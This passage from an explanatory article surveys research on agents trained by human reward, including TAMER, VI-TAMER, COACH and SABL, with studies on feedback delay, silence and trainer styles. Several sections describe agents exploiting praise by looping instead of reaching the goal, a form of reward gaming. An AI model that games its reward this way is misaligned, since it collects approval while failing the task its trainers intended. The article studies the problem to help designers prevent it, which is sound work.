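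In all three versions, people taught the task to the programs that inferred their wishes. The reward collectors learned to stay on the path, but they often walked up and down it and never went in. A simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival by the path, and punished garden tiles and backward steps, taught all six programs, so the task itself was not too hard for them. People did not adopt a similar strategy. They cut their rewards for steps along the way no more when the learner was exploiting those rewards than when it was not. In the first version, they even gave slightly larger rewards to the programs that planned ahead with a map of the grid, although these exploited the rewards most effectively. People generally found a program harder to train the better it was at collecting reward.

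These results come from short sessions with cartoon learners. Nobody told the participants that some learners added up their feedback, and 100 steps may be too few to work that out. Ho and colleagues did not test learners that people knew to be robots or AI systems, and people might well treat a robot vacuum differently from a dog. They also acknowledge that the two ways of teaching overlap. Nobody would expect a dog to understand a shock as approval, and praise is unlikely to mean "correct" to a learner that doesn't find it pleasant.

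A later study, *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020), supports the same conclusion. It found that people expect a punishment that sends a message without imposing a loss on the offender to be as effective as one that does impose a loss. In a second experiment, people preferred the punishment without a loss in some situations. These results are evidence of what people expect, which may differ from what works. The study is also not independent of the experiments with the dogs, because two of the researchers worked on both.

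### Do people give too much praise?

Knox and Stone attribute positive reward cycles to a general bias toward positive reward. Part of their evidence is that Sophie's players gave more rewards than punishments even while Sophie still got most things wrong. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) adds data from 46 people in two earlier experiments, 27 of whom had trained agents to play Tetris and 19 of whom had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. All but one gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers ended up with agents that cleared fewer than ten lines per game, and they too had given mostly positive reward.

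The 39 workers who trained the school of dogs showed no such bias. Their average response was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The set-up may explain the difference. Workers had to rate every possible step with the slider, including all the wrong ones, whereas people in a live session choose when to press a key. If they tend to press for successes and stay silent about mistakes, their feedback will be mostly positive, and the bias will come partly from when they respond.

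Nearly all of the 39 workers created a loop with balanced feedback, so loops do not require a bias. Whether a loop forms depends on how much reward and punishment its steps receive. A designer who checks only whether the total numbers of "good" and "bad" presses are similar could therefore miss the problem.

### What loops do to a trained agent

Knox and Stone measured the damage in two ways. They first fit a reward model to the recorded feedback of each of the 19 people who had trained the simulated car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed. For each model, they then had a new agent maximize the predicted reward under 15 different discount factors. At γ = 1, the agent got the worst possible score with all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 it did so with 18. With every model, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though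 it did worse at the task.

The 19 people had originally trained an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they might have responded differently to one that looked ahead. So in a second experiment, 42 online workers each trained a robot live, with its discount factor set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robot had to find water in a 30-square maze, which took at least 19 steps. The workers had one key for reward (+1) and one for punishment (−1), and training stopped after five successes or 300 steps.

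The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots learned the route. Results at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 differed statistically significantly from those at γ = 0, but results at γ = 0.7 did not. Each group had only seven to ten people. Knox and Stone searched every worker's reward model for positive reward cycles and found at least one in 35 of the 42, or 83%. (The overview of their 2014 article gives 86.6%, but its results section and the 2012 report both give 35 of 42.) Half of the people who had given mostly negative reward had also created a positive cycle.

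Unlike the people who trained dogs, some of these workers seem to have adapted. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most of them gave more punishment than reward. One worker in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. The workers who got their robots to the water at high discount factors were also among the more negative. Knox and Stone suspect this is both because the robot's behavior pushed people toward punishment and because people who kept praising failed. A designer could tell users to be stricter, but even the workers who discovered this for themselves often failed.

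A designer could also make every reward negative, for instance by subtracting 2 from each. The robot would then lose reward at every step, so it would try to end the episode as soon as possible. This works if the dock is the only way to end an episode. If a staircase also ends it and is closer than the dock, the best policy is to drive down the stairs. Knox and Stone reject this remedy because the designer would have to know in advance that every ending is good, and the trainer could no longer decide which endings to teach.

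### TAMER: acting on the next reward only

In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, a method that avoids loops by ignoring the future. It works in three steps:

1. When the trainer presses a key, the software divides the reward among the agent's most recent actions, since people need time to react.
2. A model learns to predict the human reward for each action in each state. This prediction is written Ĥ(s, a).
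3. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction: a = argmax Ĥ(s, a).

The model can take many forms. In the simplest, a table with one entry for every action in every state, each reward h corrects an entry by

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

This is the formula from Sophie's Kitchen with γ = 0, which removes the term for the next state. On square C, the robot predicts 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so it docks. It ignores the rewards it could earn by turning around. Predicting from examples is also easier than learning long-term values, and engineers have more tools for it.

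Other designers had already been setting γ low for human reward without explaining why. Engineers who program the rewards themselves rarely set it below 0.9, but when Knox and Stone asked about earlier projects with human reward, they found values of 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for Sophie, and similar or slightly higher values elsewhere. One project used 0.99, but its time steps were five milliseconds long, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% as much as an immediate one.

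TAMER works only if the trainer's feedback distinguishes the right action from the wrong ones in every state. If the vacuum's owner uses feedback to mark which places are permitted, as sixteen of the dog trainers did, a step back from C to B earns as much as a step into the dock. With γ = 0, the robot has no reason to prefer either step. With any higher γ, it would prefer to step back, because docking ends its rewards.

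Short-sightedness also leaves more work to the trainer. A far-sighted robot could in principle learn the way from a single large reward at the dock. The trainer must teach a robot with γ = 0 what to do on each square, and if someone moves a cupboard into its usual route, the robot can't work out another because it doesn't know the destination. It also can't discover a better route than the one its trainer had in mind.

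### VI-TAMER: letting the task continue

The robot in the corridor gets more reward by looping than by docking because docking ends the reward. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), tested what happens if the reward continues. When the agent reaches the goal, the software puts it back at the start, and the learning algorithm treats this as an ordinary step. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a task continuing, as opposed to episodic.

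In the corridor, a robot that always moves forward now earns 1 at every step without end, because docking takes it back to A. Its return is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, that is 10, compared with 4.74 for going back and forth between B and C, so docking has become the best way to collect reward. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the best policy in a continuing task, so an overly generous trainer does no harm there. In an episodic task it can change the best policy, because an agent that finishes sooner loses the extra amount for each step it no longer takes.

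To exploit this, an agent has to look ahead. VI-TAMER takes its predictions of human reward from TAMER and combines them with value iteration, a standard planning method. The agent knows where each action leads. If s′ is the state that follows from action a in state s, and V(s) is the estimated value of a state, the planner repeats this update for every state:

V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s, a) + γ V(s′)]

In the maze, VI-TAMER went through all 30 squares about 40 times between one robot step and the next, so that its plan reflected the trainer's latest feedback.

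Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in the continuing form and analyzed the sessions of 107 people. Robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now learned the route about equally often, with 0.99 slightly ahead. Only robots with a discount factor of 1 did worse, which is unsurprising, because the sum of endless rewards has no limit unless later ones count for less. Strict training was also no longer an advantage. With discount factors up to 0.9, the successful robots had received relatively more praise.

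The short-sighted robots coped less well when the task changed. Knox and Stone took the trained robots that had mastered the route and started them from each of ten squares off the best path. Of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten squares, and success was less common at lower discount factors. When the researchers then blocked the best path just before the water, nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with γ = 0.7 or 0. The robots may have differed in how much of the maze they had seen during training, which could explain part of the gap in the first test. Still, the far-sighted robots seem to have learned something about where the water was, while the others had mostly learned which way to turn.

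### When the agent cannot plan everything

A computer can go through thirty squares 40 times in less than a second, but a robot in a real house faces far too many combinations of positions, objects and people for that. Knox and Stone therefore built a version that explores only possible paths of up to 40 steps from the robot's current position. Many common learning algorithms similarly update nearby states more often than distant ones.

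The problem came back even though the task was continuing and γ was 0.99. Robots typically needed 70 steps to reach the water for the first time with the complete planner and 250 with the partial planner. Far fewer robots with the partial planner reached the water ten times before training ended. The continuing task no longer had a clear advantage over the episodic one.

Knox and Stone suspect that praise makes familiar places too attractive. All values start at 0, and each update near the robot adds some of the trainer's mostly positive reward. Distant squares get no updates and stay at 0, so the robot remains where it has earned praise. The trainer cannot give feedback on squares that the robot never visits. Higher starting values for unknown squares would encourage exploration, but the robot would then spend a long time doing things that the trainer has discouraged. The trainer might conclude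 that the robot cannot learn.

A further experiment added a pit that sent the robot back to the start and was closer than the water. The complete planner in the continuing task again did best. In the episodic task, however, the partial planner did better than the complete one. Knox and Stone think this was because the partial planner was less likely to find the loops in its trainer's feedback. As with the dogs, the learner that was better at collecting reward did worse at the task, so upgrading a robot's planner without changing the feedback could make the robot worse at its job.

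### Inferring the policy that the trainer has in mind

The two programs that people trained successfully in the experiments by Ho and colleagues do not add up rewards at all. They treat feedback as evidence about the teacher's target policy π, which is the behavior that the teacher wants to see. Each program starts with a probability for every policy that the teacher might have in mind and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence:

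P(π | feedback) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each factor after P(π) is the likelihood of one piece of feedback f, given that the agent took action a in state s and the teacher wants π. Ho and colleagues assumed that teachers tend to reward an action that matches the target policy and punish one that does not:

- if the action matches, the likelihood of f is 1 / (1 + e^(−2f))
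- if it does not match, the likelihood of f is 1 / (1 + e^(2f))

The first expression divided by the second is e^(2f). A reward of +1 therefore multiplies the odds that the action was right by 7.4. A reward of +0.5 multiplies them by 2.7, and a response of 0 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose the vacuum on square B initially assigns equal probability to "forward" and "back" being what its owner wants. After one "good" for a step forward, the probability of "forward" is 88%, and after a second it is 98%. Turning around to repeat the step would only raise that probability further. No amount of praise on B makes turning back on C more attractive, so praise no longer gives the vacuum a reason to loop.

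This method has its own problems. The nine-tile grid already allows 2,592 policies, and each added tile multiplies that number. The program can avoid listing them all if it considers each tile separately, but then feedback on one tile doesn't help it learn what to do on the next, and the teacher has to teach every step, as with TAMER. To generalize, the program needs assumptions about which policies are plausible. One of the two programs considered only the 398 policies that would make sense if some tiles were good, some bad and the rest neutral. In the first two versions of the experiment with real learners, people trained this program more slowly than the one without such assumptions. It interpreted praise along the path to mean that the path tiles themselves were good, and people first had to teach it that only the house mattered.

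The likelihoods are also assumptions about the teacher, and they fit people who signal correct actions. If a teacher instead marked permitted places, the program would receive equal evidence for going forward and going back. A designer using this method should therefore find out how the intended users teach, or have the program infer which of several teaching styles a user follows. It also matters whether a response of 0 carries no information, since people may stay silent for a reason.

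### Choosing a rule for the robot

Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical applications and left far-sighted learning from human reward to research until someone solves the problem of partial planning. Their advice fits the experiments with dogs, because an agent that considers only the next reward comes close to treating each press as "that was right". Short-sighted learning suits tasks in which a person can watch most of the relevant situations and is patient enough to comment on them.

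If the goal is known in advance, the owner does not have to teach it with the buttons. The vacuum's manufacturer can program the dock as the destination and have the robot plan its own route, so it can still get there when someone moves a cupboard. The owner's presses then only need to influence how the robot drives, such as whether it squeezes behind the sofa. But the owner can no longer teach it a new destination by praise, and would need another way to do that, such as tapping a place on a map.

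If the agent does plan with predicted human reward, the designer should look for loops before letting it act. The test that Ho and colleagues applied to the slider values also works for a reward model. The designer computes the best policy, simulates an episode, and checks whether the agent returns to a state it has already visited. A loop may be harmless in a task that requires repetition, such as patrolling a building, so someone has to look at what the agent is repeating. In a house too complex to search completely, a simulation without loops doesn't rule out loops in situations it didn't reach.

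## Allowing for delay, silence and changing standards

The software receives each key press as a value and a time. Before the agent can learn from it, whether as a reward or as a message, the software has to infer which action the person meant and what standard they applied. It also has to handle periods when the person presses nothing.

### Matching a press to an action

People need at least 0.2 seconds to react to what they see, and a robot that acts several times a second has moved on by then. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, handled this delay with probabilities. They describe it with a density function f(x), a curve that is higher where a delay of x seconds is more likely. If a step began b seconds before the press and ended a seconds before it, its share of the reward is the area under the curve between those times:

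share = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

This is the probability that the press was about that step, so the shares of all recent steps add up to 1.

For example, the vacuum's owner presses "good" because the robot swerved around the cat's water bowl. The press comes 0.7 seconds after the swerve began, and each step lasts 0.3 seconds. The simplest delay curve is flat, which here means that every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely. Each step's share of the credit is then the fraction of this 0.6-second window that it fills.

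| Step | Seconds before the press | Time inside the window | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive toward the bowl | 1.0 to 0.7 | 0.1 s | 0.17 |
| Swerve (the step the owner meant) | 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.3 s | 0.50 |
| Drive on | 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.2 s | 0.33 |
| Turn toward the curtain | 0.1 to 0 | 0 s | 0 |

Software that credited only the latest step would have rewarded the turn toward the curtain. Dividing the reward among nearby steps gives the swerve half and its neighbors the rest. If the robot does different things before and after each swerve, the misplaced credit is spread over many actions, while the swerve gets half the reward every time. But if the same steps always come in the same order, more button presses won't show which step the person meant to reward.

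The method assumes that each press is about a single step. Knox and Stone expected this to be wrong at times, but thought that spreading the credit would limit the harm. The curve is also a guess about how quickly the trainer responds. People take longer to respond when they have more to search through on a screen, so a curve that fits reactions to a loud bump may be too early for judgments about a crowded room.

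When actions are slow and separate, the software doesn't need to calculate how to spread credit over several of them. In Tetris, where each action was the final placement of a piece, the agent acted less than once a second, so trainers could respond to each placement before the next. The simulated car in the valley acted every 0.15 seconds, so its software had to spread the credit. Knox and Stone judged several seconds per step to be slow enough and several steps per second too fast, but did not look for the exact threshold. In between, the software can assume a fixed delay. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in Minecraft with steps of just over a second, and set the delay to one step. Each press also counted toward earlier steps, with less weight for older ones, so that trainers could judge whole sequences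 of actions.

A designer can sometimes slow the agent down instead. Peng, Loftin and colleagues, in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, had 30 online workers train a virtual dog to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog learned 77.8% of the tasks when it took small steps in quick succession, and 91% to 93% with larger steps, slower steps or both. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but a plausible cause is that some workers pressed "bad" twice for one mistake. The first press made the dog plan a different action, and the second arrived before the dog had carried it out, which could send the dog back to its mistake. A drawback of slower steps was that workers ran 37% fewer training sessions with the slow dogs.

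### Praise that depends on the agent's record

Even when every press is matched to the right action, a trainer may later respond differently to the same action. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, and recommended giving recent feedback more weight. Earlier projects had found that trainers give less feedback over time, which is consistent with rising standards but could also be due to fatigue.

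*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment designed to rule out tiredness. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green, an alright dog avoided it by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog kept to its type for two episodes. In the third, every dog took the alright dog's detour, and the researchers compared responses to the first step of that detour. Workers responded on a slider from −50 to 50, where 0 meant doing nothing.

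| Dog's behavior in the first two episodes | Mean response to the detour | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step if the dog had been bad and punished it otherwise. The responses after bad behavior differed significantly from those in each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Tiredness could weaken a response, but it would not turn praise into punishment.

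MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

As before, Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s. V(s) is the average of these values, weighted by how often the current policy picks each action. Suppose the vacuum has three routes to the dock: through the water bowl (worth 2), around the sofa (worth 6) or straight down the hall (worth 9). It takes its usual route 90% of the time and each of the others 5%.

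| Usual route | V(s) | Advantage of the sofa route | Advantage of the hall route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the bowl | 2.55 | +3.45 | +6.45 |
| Around the sofa | 5.95 | +0.05 | +3.05 |
| Down the hall | 8.50 | −2.50 | +0.50 |

The sofa route deserves praise while the robot still drives through the bowl, but criticism once the robot has learned to use the hall. Praise for the hall route shrinks toward zero as the robot adopts it. A trainer who responds this way can encourage a partial improvement without having to keep praising it, and can stop giving feedback once the robot has learned the task.

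The virtual dogs fit this description only partly. An alright dog that repeats its detour has not changed, so the advantage of the detour is about zero, yet the people who judged this dog gave the most negative responses. The good dog had become worse, but people punished it no more severely than the alright dog. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, rewards for correct steps also stayed clearly positive after a week of perfect behavior. People seem to judge behavior against both what the learner did before and a fixed idea of what is right.

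### COACH, step by step

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is the learning method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on the advantage function. In ordinary actor-critic learning, one part of the program, the actor, holds the policy, and another part, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each action was than usual. In COACH the trainer replaces the critic. The policy gives every action a probability, which depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ. The real-time version repeats these steps:

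1. The agent picks an action a in state s according to the probabilities π(a | s).
2. The software adds up any presses since the last step to get the feedback f.
3. It goes back d steps, to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and calculates ∇ log π for the action the agent took then. This is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely.
4. It adds this direction to a running record e, the eligibility trace, in which older actions fade by a factor λ per step: e ← λe + ∇ log π.
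5. It moves the policy in the recorded direction if f is positive and in the opposite direction if f is negative: θ ← θ + α f e.

For example, a robot chooses between two actions, with one adjustable preference for each, a learning rate α of 0.5, and no delay or older actions to consider. Pressing "good" once raises the probability of the praised action from 50% to 62%, but only to 91% if it is already 90%. When nobody presses anything, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

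TAMER, which learns to predict the size of each reward, can become less likely to repeat an action after praise. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They first taught it with many rapid rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this once, and the robot drove forward. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted for staying still, so its prediction for staying still fell below its prediction for driving forward. In COACH, any positive reward makes the rewarded action more likely.

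The researchers used COACH to teach the same robot five behaviors, each in under two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the software assumed that the trainer's feedback lagged by six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The trainer had buttons for +1, −1 and +4. Credit for earlier actions faded by half in less than half a second with the first two buttons, but took almost four minutes with +4, so that button could reward a whole sequence. The trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and pressed +4 when it arrived. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviors but failed at the two that combined several parts.

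These demonstrations show what COACH can do with a skilled trainer. The only trainer co-wrote the article and deliberately used the feedback strategies that COACH supports. The researchers did not measure how well members of the public would train it.

Arumugam and colleagues later extended COACH to a neural network that learned Minecraft tasks from raw screen images with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. They also had the agent always take its most probable action instead of picking at random, because people found a mixture of actions hard to judge. This departs from the mathematics behind the method, which requires random choices.

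MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if feedback follows the advantage function. But in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues pointed out that COACH leaves out the discount factor, so it can settle on a policy that gives distant rewards too much weight. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They proved that it converges whether the feedback is the advantage, the task's reward, or 1 for right actions and 0 for wrong ones.

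The proofs assume a perfectly consistent trainer. The one for right and wrong actions also assumes that rewards continue forever, so it does not cover a corridor where docking ends the rewards and the agent can gain reward by looping. Michael Littman co-wrote all three of these articles on COACH, so they do not independently confirm that people's feedback follows the advantage function. A designer can safely conclude that trainers' standards change, but should test the exact formula on the intended users.

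### What a missing press means

Neither COACH nor TAMER learns anything when the trainer is silent. Knox and Stone chose this for TAMER because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention. But silence can be informative. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behavior and rarely punish, so a dog that gets nothing has probably made a mistake. If the trainer only scolds, silence probably means the dog has done well.

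Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, found both styles among people who trained a virtual dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds from one of 12 points at the edge of the screen, and the dog had to run toward the correct edge. The researchers sorted the sessions by whether people responded to more than half of the dog's correct actions and more than half of its mistakes. Among volunteers, many of them recruited from dog-training communities, 125 sessions were reward-focused, meaning people praised correct actions and mostly stayed silent after mistakes. Another 93 were balanced, meaning people usually responded to both. Six were punishment-focused, and three had few responses of either kind. Among paid online workers, about 86% of sessions were balanced and 11% reward-focused. Replacing the dog with a robot made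 no significant difference.

Strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL) is a method that Loftin and colleagues developed to use this information. Like the programs that people trained successfully in the work of Ho and colleagues, it uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions the trainer considers right. It adds silence as a third possible response, next to reward and punishment. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems right with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. This gives

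P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

With ε = 0.05, an action that starts with a 50% chance of being right fares as follows after one silence:

| Trainer's style | μ₊ | μ₋ | P(silence \| right) | P(silence \| wrong) | Chance that the action is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 14% |
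| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 86% |

An explicit "good" raises the chance to 95% in all three cases. SABL itself needs to know the trainer's style in advance. An extended version called I-SABL infers the style during training. In some situations, explicit feedback soon establishes which action is right. The software can then check whether this trainer is silent more often after right or wrong actions, and apply the answer to situations in which it has received little else. It starts from a random policy, weighs all combinations of μ₊ and μ₋ by how well they explain the session so far, and gives each action in each situation a score:

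score = c × (rewards − punishments) + k × silences

The number c is always positive, while k is positive if silence tends to mean "right" and negative if it tends to mean "wrong". The software picks the actions with the highest scores, recalculates c and k, and repeats this until the policy stops changing.

In the first volunteer study, 71 people completed at least one training session. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that averaged feedback as numbers. This result supports treating feedback as evidence. It does not show that silence helps, because SABL assumed a balanced trainer and so learned nothing from silence. In the second study, which 26 people completed, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Most of these trainers were reward-focused, so SABL discarded much of what they were communicating.

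Assuming the wrong style for a trainer can be worse than ignoring style. In simulations with a reward-focused trainer, SABL needed 65 steps to identify the task when it assumed the right style and 153 when it used the balanced assumption, while I-SABL needed 69. When SABL assumed the opposite style, it usually failed to identify the task because it counted every silence after a mistake as approval. A designer who does not know the users' styles should therefore ignore silence at first, or infer its meaning from each user's record.

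I-SABL assumes that a trainer's style stays the same, and it does not account for delay. In the first volunteer study, about 85% of sessions followed a single style throughout. But the workers who taught the dog to follow commands mostly stayed silent after both right and wrong steps, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the dog often behaving correctly without help. When workers stopped punishing mistakes and fell silent, the dog had already learned the command in 90% of cases. They seem to have switched from teaching to testing, and software that keeps interpreting their silence in the old way may unlearn the command it has just learned.

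### Feedback that people volunteer and feedback on request

Software can avoid silence by asking for feedback, but people may respond differently when asked than when they comment unprompted. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes a virtual-reality experiment that compared the two. Participants sorted crates by color while a humanoid robot delivered and collected them, crossing paths with two other robots. They could answer the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumb up or down. One group opened the question whenever they liked. For the other, it popped up after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

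Of the 48 people who finished, the researchers left out four who had given no feedback, leaving 23 who volunteered feedback and 21 who answered requests. After a session of up to 15 minutes, the participants filled in questionnaires on how safe and in control they had felt and how demanding the work had been. The software also recorded how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each response.

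People gave 9.2 responses on average when the system asked for feedback and 5.2 when they chose when to give it. The extra responses did not make the work measurably more demanding. But 93% of the requested responses were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones, and the requested responses were only weakly related to how safe people felt. A one-unit rise in the normalized safety score multiplied the odds of a thumbs up by about 2.9 in the group that volunteered feedback and by about 1.07 in the group that was asked for it. The difference between the groups was 1.0 on the log-odds scale (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9), so the direction of the effect is fairly clear, but the effect could be very small or very large.

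*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also suggests that volunteered feedback is more sensitive to physical danger, but its estimates do not support this. The difference between the groups was 0.16, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.35, and was in the opposite direction. Near-collisions with the participant were associated with slightly fewer thumbs up in the group that answered requests, but not in the group that volunteered feedback.

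Some of the positive answers may be due to the timing of the request, which appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, when people had a reason to be pleased. The robots also always stopped in time, so the distance was in a sense always "sufficient". The participants were recruited from within the research institute. No robot learned from their feedback, so the experiment cannot show which kind of feedback would train a better robot. People rated their safety only afterward, so those who had complained during the session may have given lower ratings partly to be consistent.

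A designer can collect both unprompted and requested feedback by providing a button that is always available and asking occasional questions at moments unrelated to the agent's success. The software should record which responses it requested, because an unprompted "good" is different evidence from a "good" given in answer to a question. Unprompted feedback has its own bias, since it comes only from people who care enough to give it.

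### Signs of trouble in the log

To find these faults later, the designer needs a log of when each action and press happened, the policy version at that moment, and every question the software asked, including those nobody answered.

| Pattern in the log | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Presses peak at a fixed time after obvious events such as bumps, but the software credits later steps | The assumed delay is too short | Measure the time from obvious events to the next press and refit the curve |
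| Two "bad" presses come close together, and the agent changes its action in between and then changes back | The second press hit the corrected action | Treat quick repeats as one press, or slow the agent down |
| The same action in the same situation earns praise early and criticism later | The trainer's standard has risen | Compare the responses with the agent's usual behavior at the time |
| The agent abandons an action just after receiving mild praise for it | The software takes a small reward as a lower target | Replay the session with an update that strengthens any praised action |
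| One user almost never presses "bad", and the agent keeps repeating mistakes that get no response | The user's silence means "wrong" | Compare silence after right and wrong actions in situations where the right one is known |
| Nearly all requested answers are positive, while volunteered ones vary | The timing or wording of the question invites approval | Ask at random moments and reword the question |

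Fewer presses toward the end of a session could mean that the trainer is tired, satisfied or no longer in the room. If the remaining presses include criticism of actions that used to earn praise, the trainer is still watching and has probably raised the standard. If the presses stop soon after the first successful runs, the trainer may be testing the agent, and the software should hold the policy steady until the next press. When the reason is unclear from the log, the app can ask whether the trainer is still teaching, which takes one tap to answer.

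## Designing an agent that people can teach

A trainer who stops giving feedback because the agent seems to have learned the task may be wrong. The vacuum's owner might watch the robot reach the dock three evenings in a row and put the app away, although the robot has only learned to drive toward the kitchen light. Thomaz and Cakmak write in *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* that a good instructor keeps a mental model of what the learner understands and adjusts the teaching to it. Children help their instructors by looking puzzled or asking a question, but the vacuum's owner can only watch how the robot drives.

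### What teachers get wrong about the learner

*Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes a 2010 pilot study in which nine people taught concepts to a humanoid robot named Simon. To teach Simon what a "house" is, a teacher laid two paper shapes on the table, one above the other, and said whether the pair was a house. Teachers could also test Simon on a pair. They stopped when they thought Simon had learned the concept or was no longer improving, so how much it learned depended on their sense of its progress. For eight of the nine, that sense was unrelated to Simon's accuracy. Some thought Simon was only halfway to learning a concept when it had already learned it perfectly.

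Teachers also overlook things a robot can do. Thomaz and Cakmak had 14 people place objects in front of Junior, a small robot that learned what happens when it pokes or grasps things. About four never noticed that a poke could tip some objects over, so they gave Junior no examples of tipping. But people were good at teaching what they did understand. One box opened only in certain positions, and people moved it in tiny steps around those positions. Junior learned to predict when the box would open better from their examples than from 756 trials spread evenly over the table.

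Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues, in *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning*, describe teaching as maintaining common ground, which they compare to a bulletin board shared by teacher and learner. The board holds the state of the task, what the learner knows so far, and whose turn it is. When the teacher's and learner's versions differ, repairing the mismatch drives the learning. A designer has to decide what the agent should post on the board.

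### Gaze and hesitation

Thomaz and Breazeal tested gaze as a simple signal in another version of Sophie's Kitchen. All players could give guidance, but for one group Sophie also looked at an object before acting on it. According to MacQuarrie, a longer look meant that Sophie's choice was less certain. If Sophie looks at the spoon for a long time, the player has time to mark the bowl instead. If she is already looking at the right object, the player doesn't need to click on it.

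In 2015, Li, Whiteson and colleagues wrote in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* that the gaze reduced redundant guidance but did not further improve Sophie's learning. The player benefited by having less to do. Because gazing also slowed Sophie down, the extra time may have helped players too, in addition to knowing where Sophie was looking.

Gaze can also keep people from teaching in strange ways. *Sophie's Kitchen*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, reports that players changed how they gave rewards as their idea of the agent changed. A player with a wrong idea of Sophie may therefore reward it in unhelpful ways. *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Cakmak, 2009) reports that Junior reduced errors by making its state visible to its teachers.

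### Two bar graphs above a Tetris board

An agent without a face can display numbers. Li, Hung and colleagues tested two such displays in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), with people training a TAMER agent to play Tetris. The trainers could train the agent from home as often as they liked for seven days. Seventy people signed up, and 51 provided usable data. Sixteen of them saw only the game, 16 also saw a bar for the number of lines the agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a bar for the agent's uncertainty about each move.

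The uncertainty bar measured how unfamiliar the current board was:

U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current board to the three most similar boards on which the trainer had given feedback. If they are 2, 4 and 6, U is 3.2. If the trainer now presses a key, the current board becomes one of the boards with feedback, so the three distances become 0, 2 and 4, and U drops to 1.2 whether the press was correct or careless.

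| Measure | Performance display | Uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training, compared with no display | +220% | +128% |
| Pieces placed during training | +565% | +274% |
| Key presses | +165% | +390% |
| Lines per game cleared by the final agent (927 with no display) | 1,242 | 645 |

The percentages come from the 2013 article. The 2015 article gives the same increases as "times more", so the true ratios could be somewhat smaller. Either way, people who saw the uncertainty display gave the most feedback and trained the worst agents. People who saw the performance display trained for much longer but pressed a key for a smaller share of the pieces.

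The increases in key presses were statistically significant for both displays, but the differences in lines cleared were not (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). The summaries of both articles nevertheless say that the performance display improved the agents. With 16 to 19 people per group, that display's effect on learning remains uncertain.

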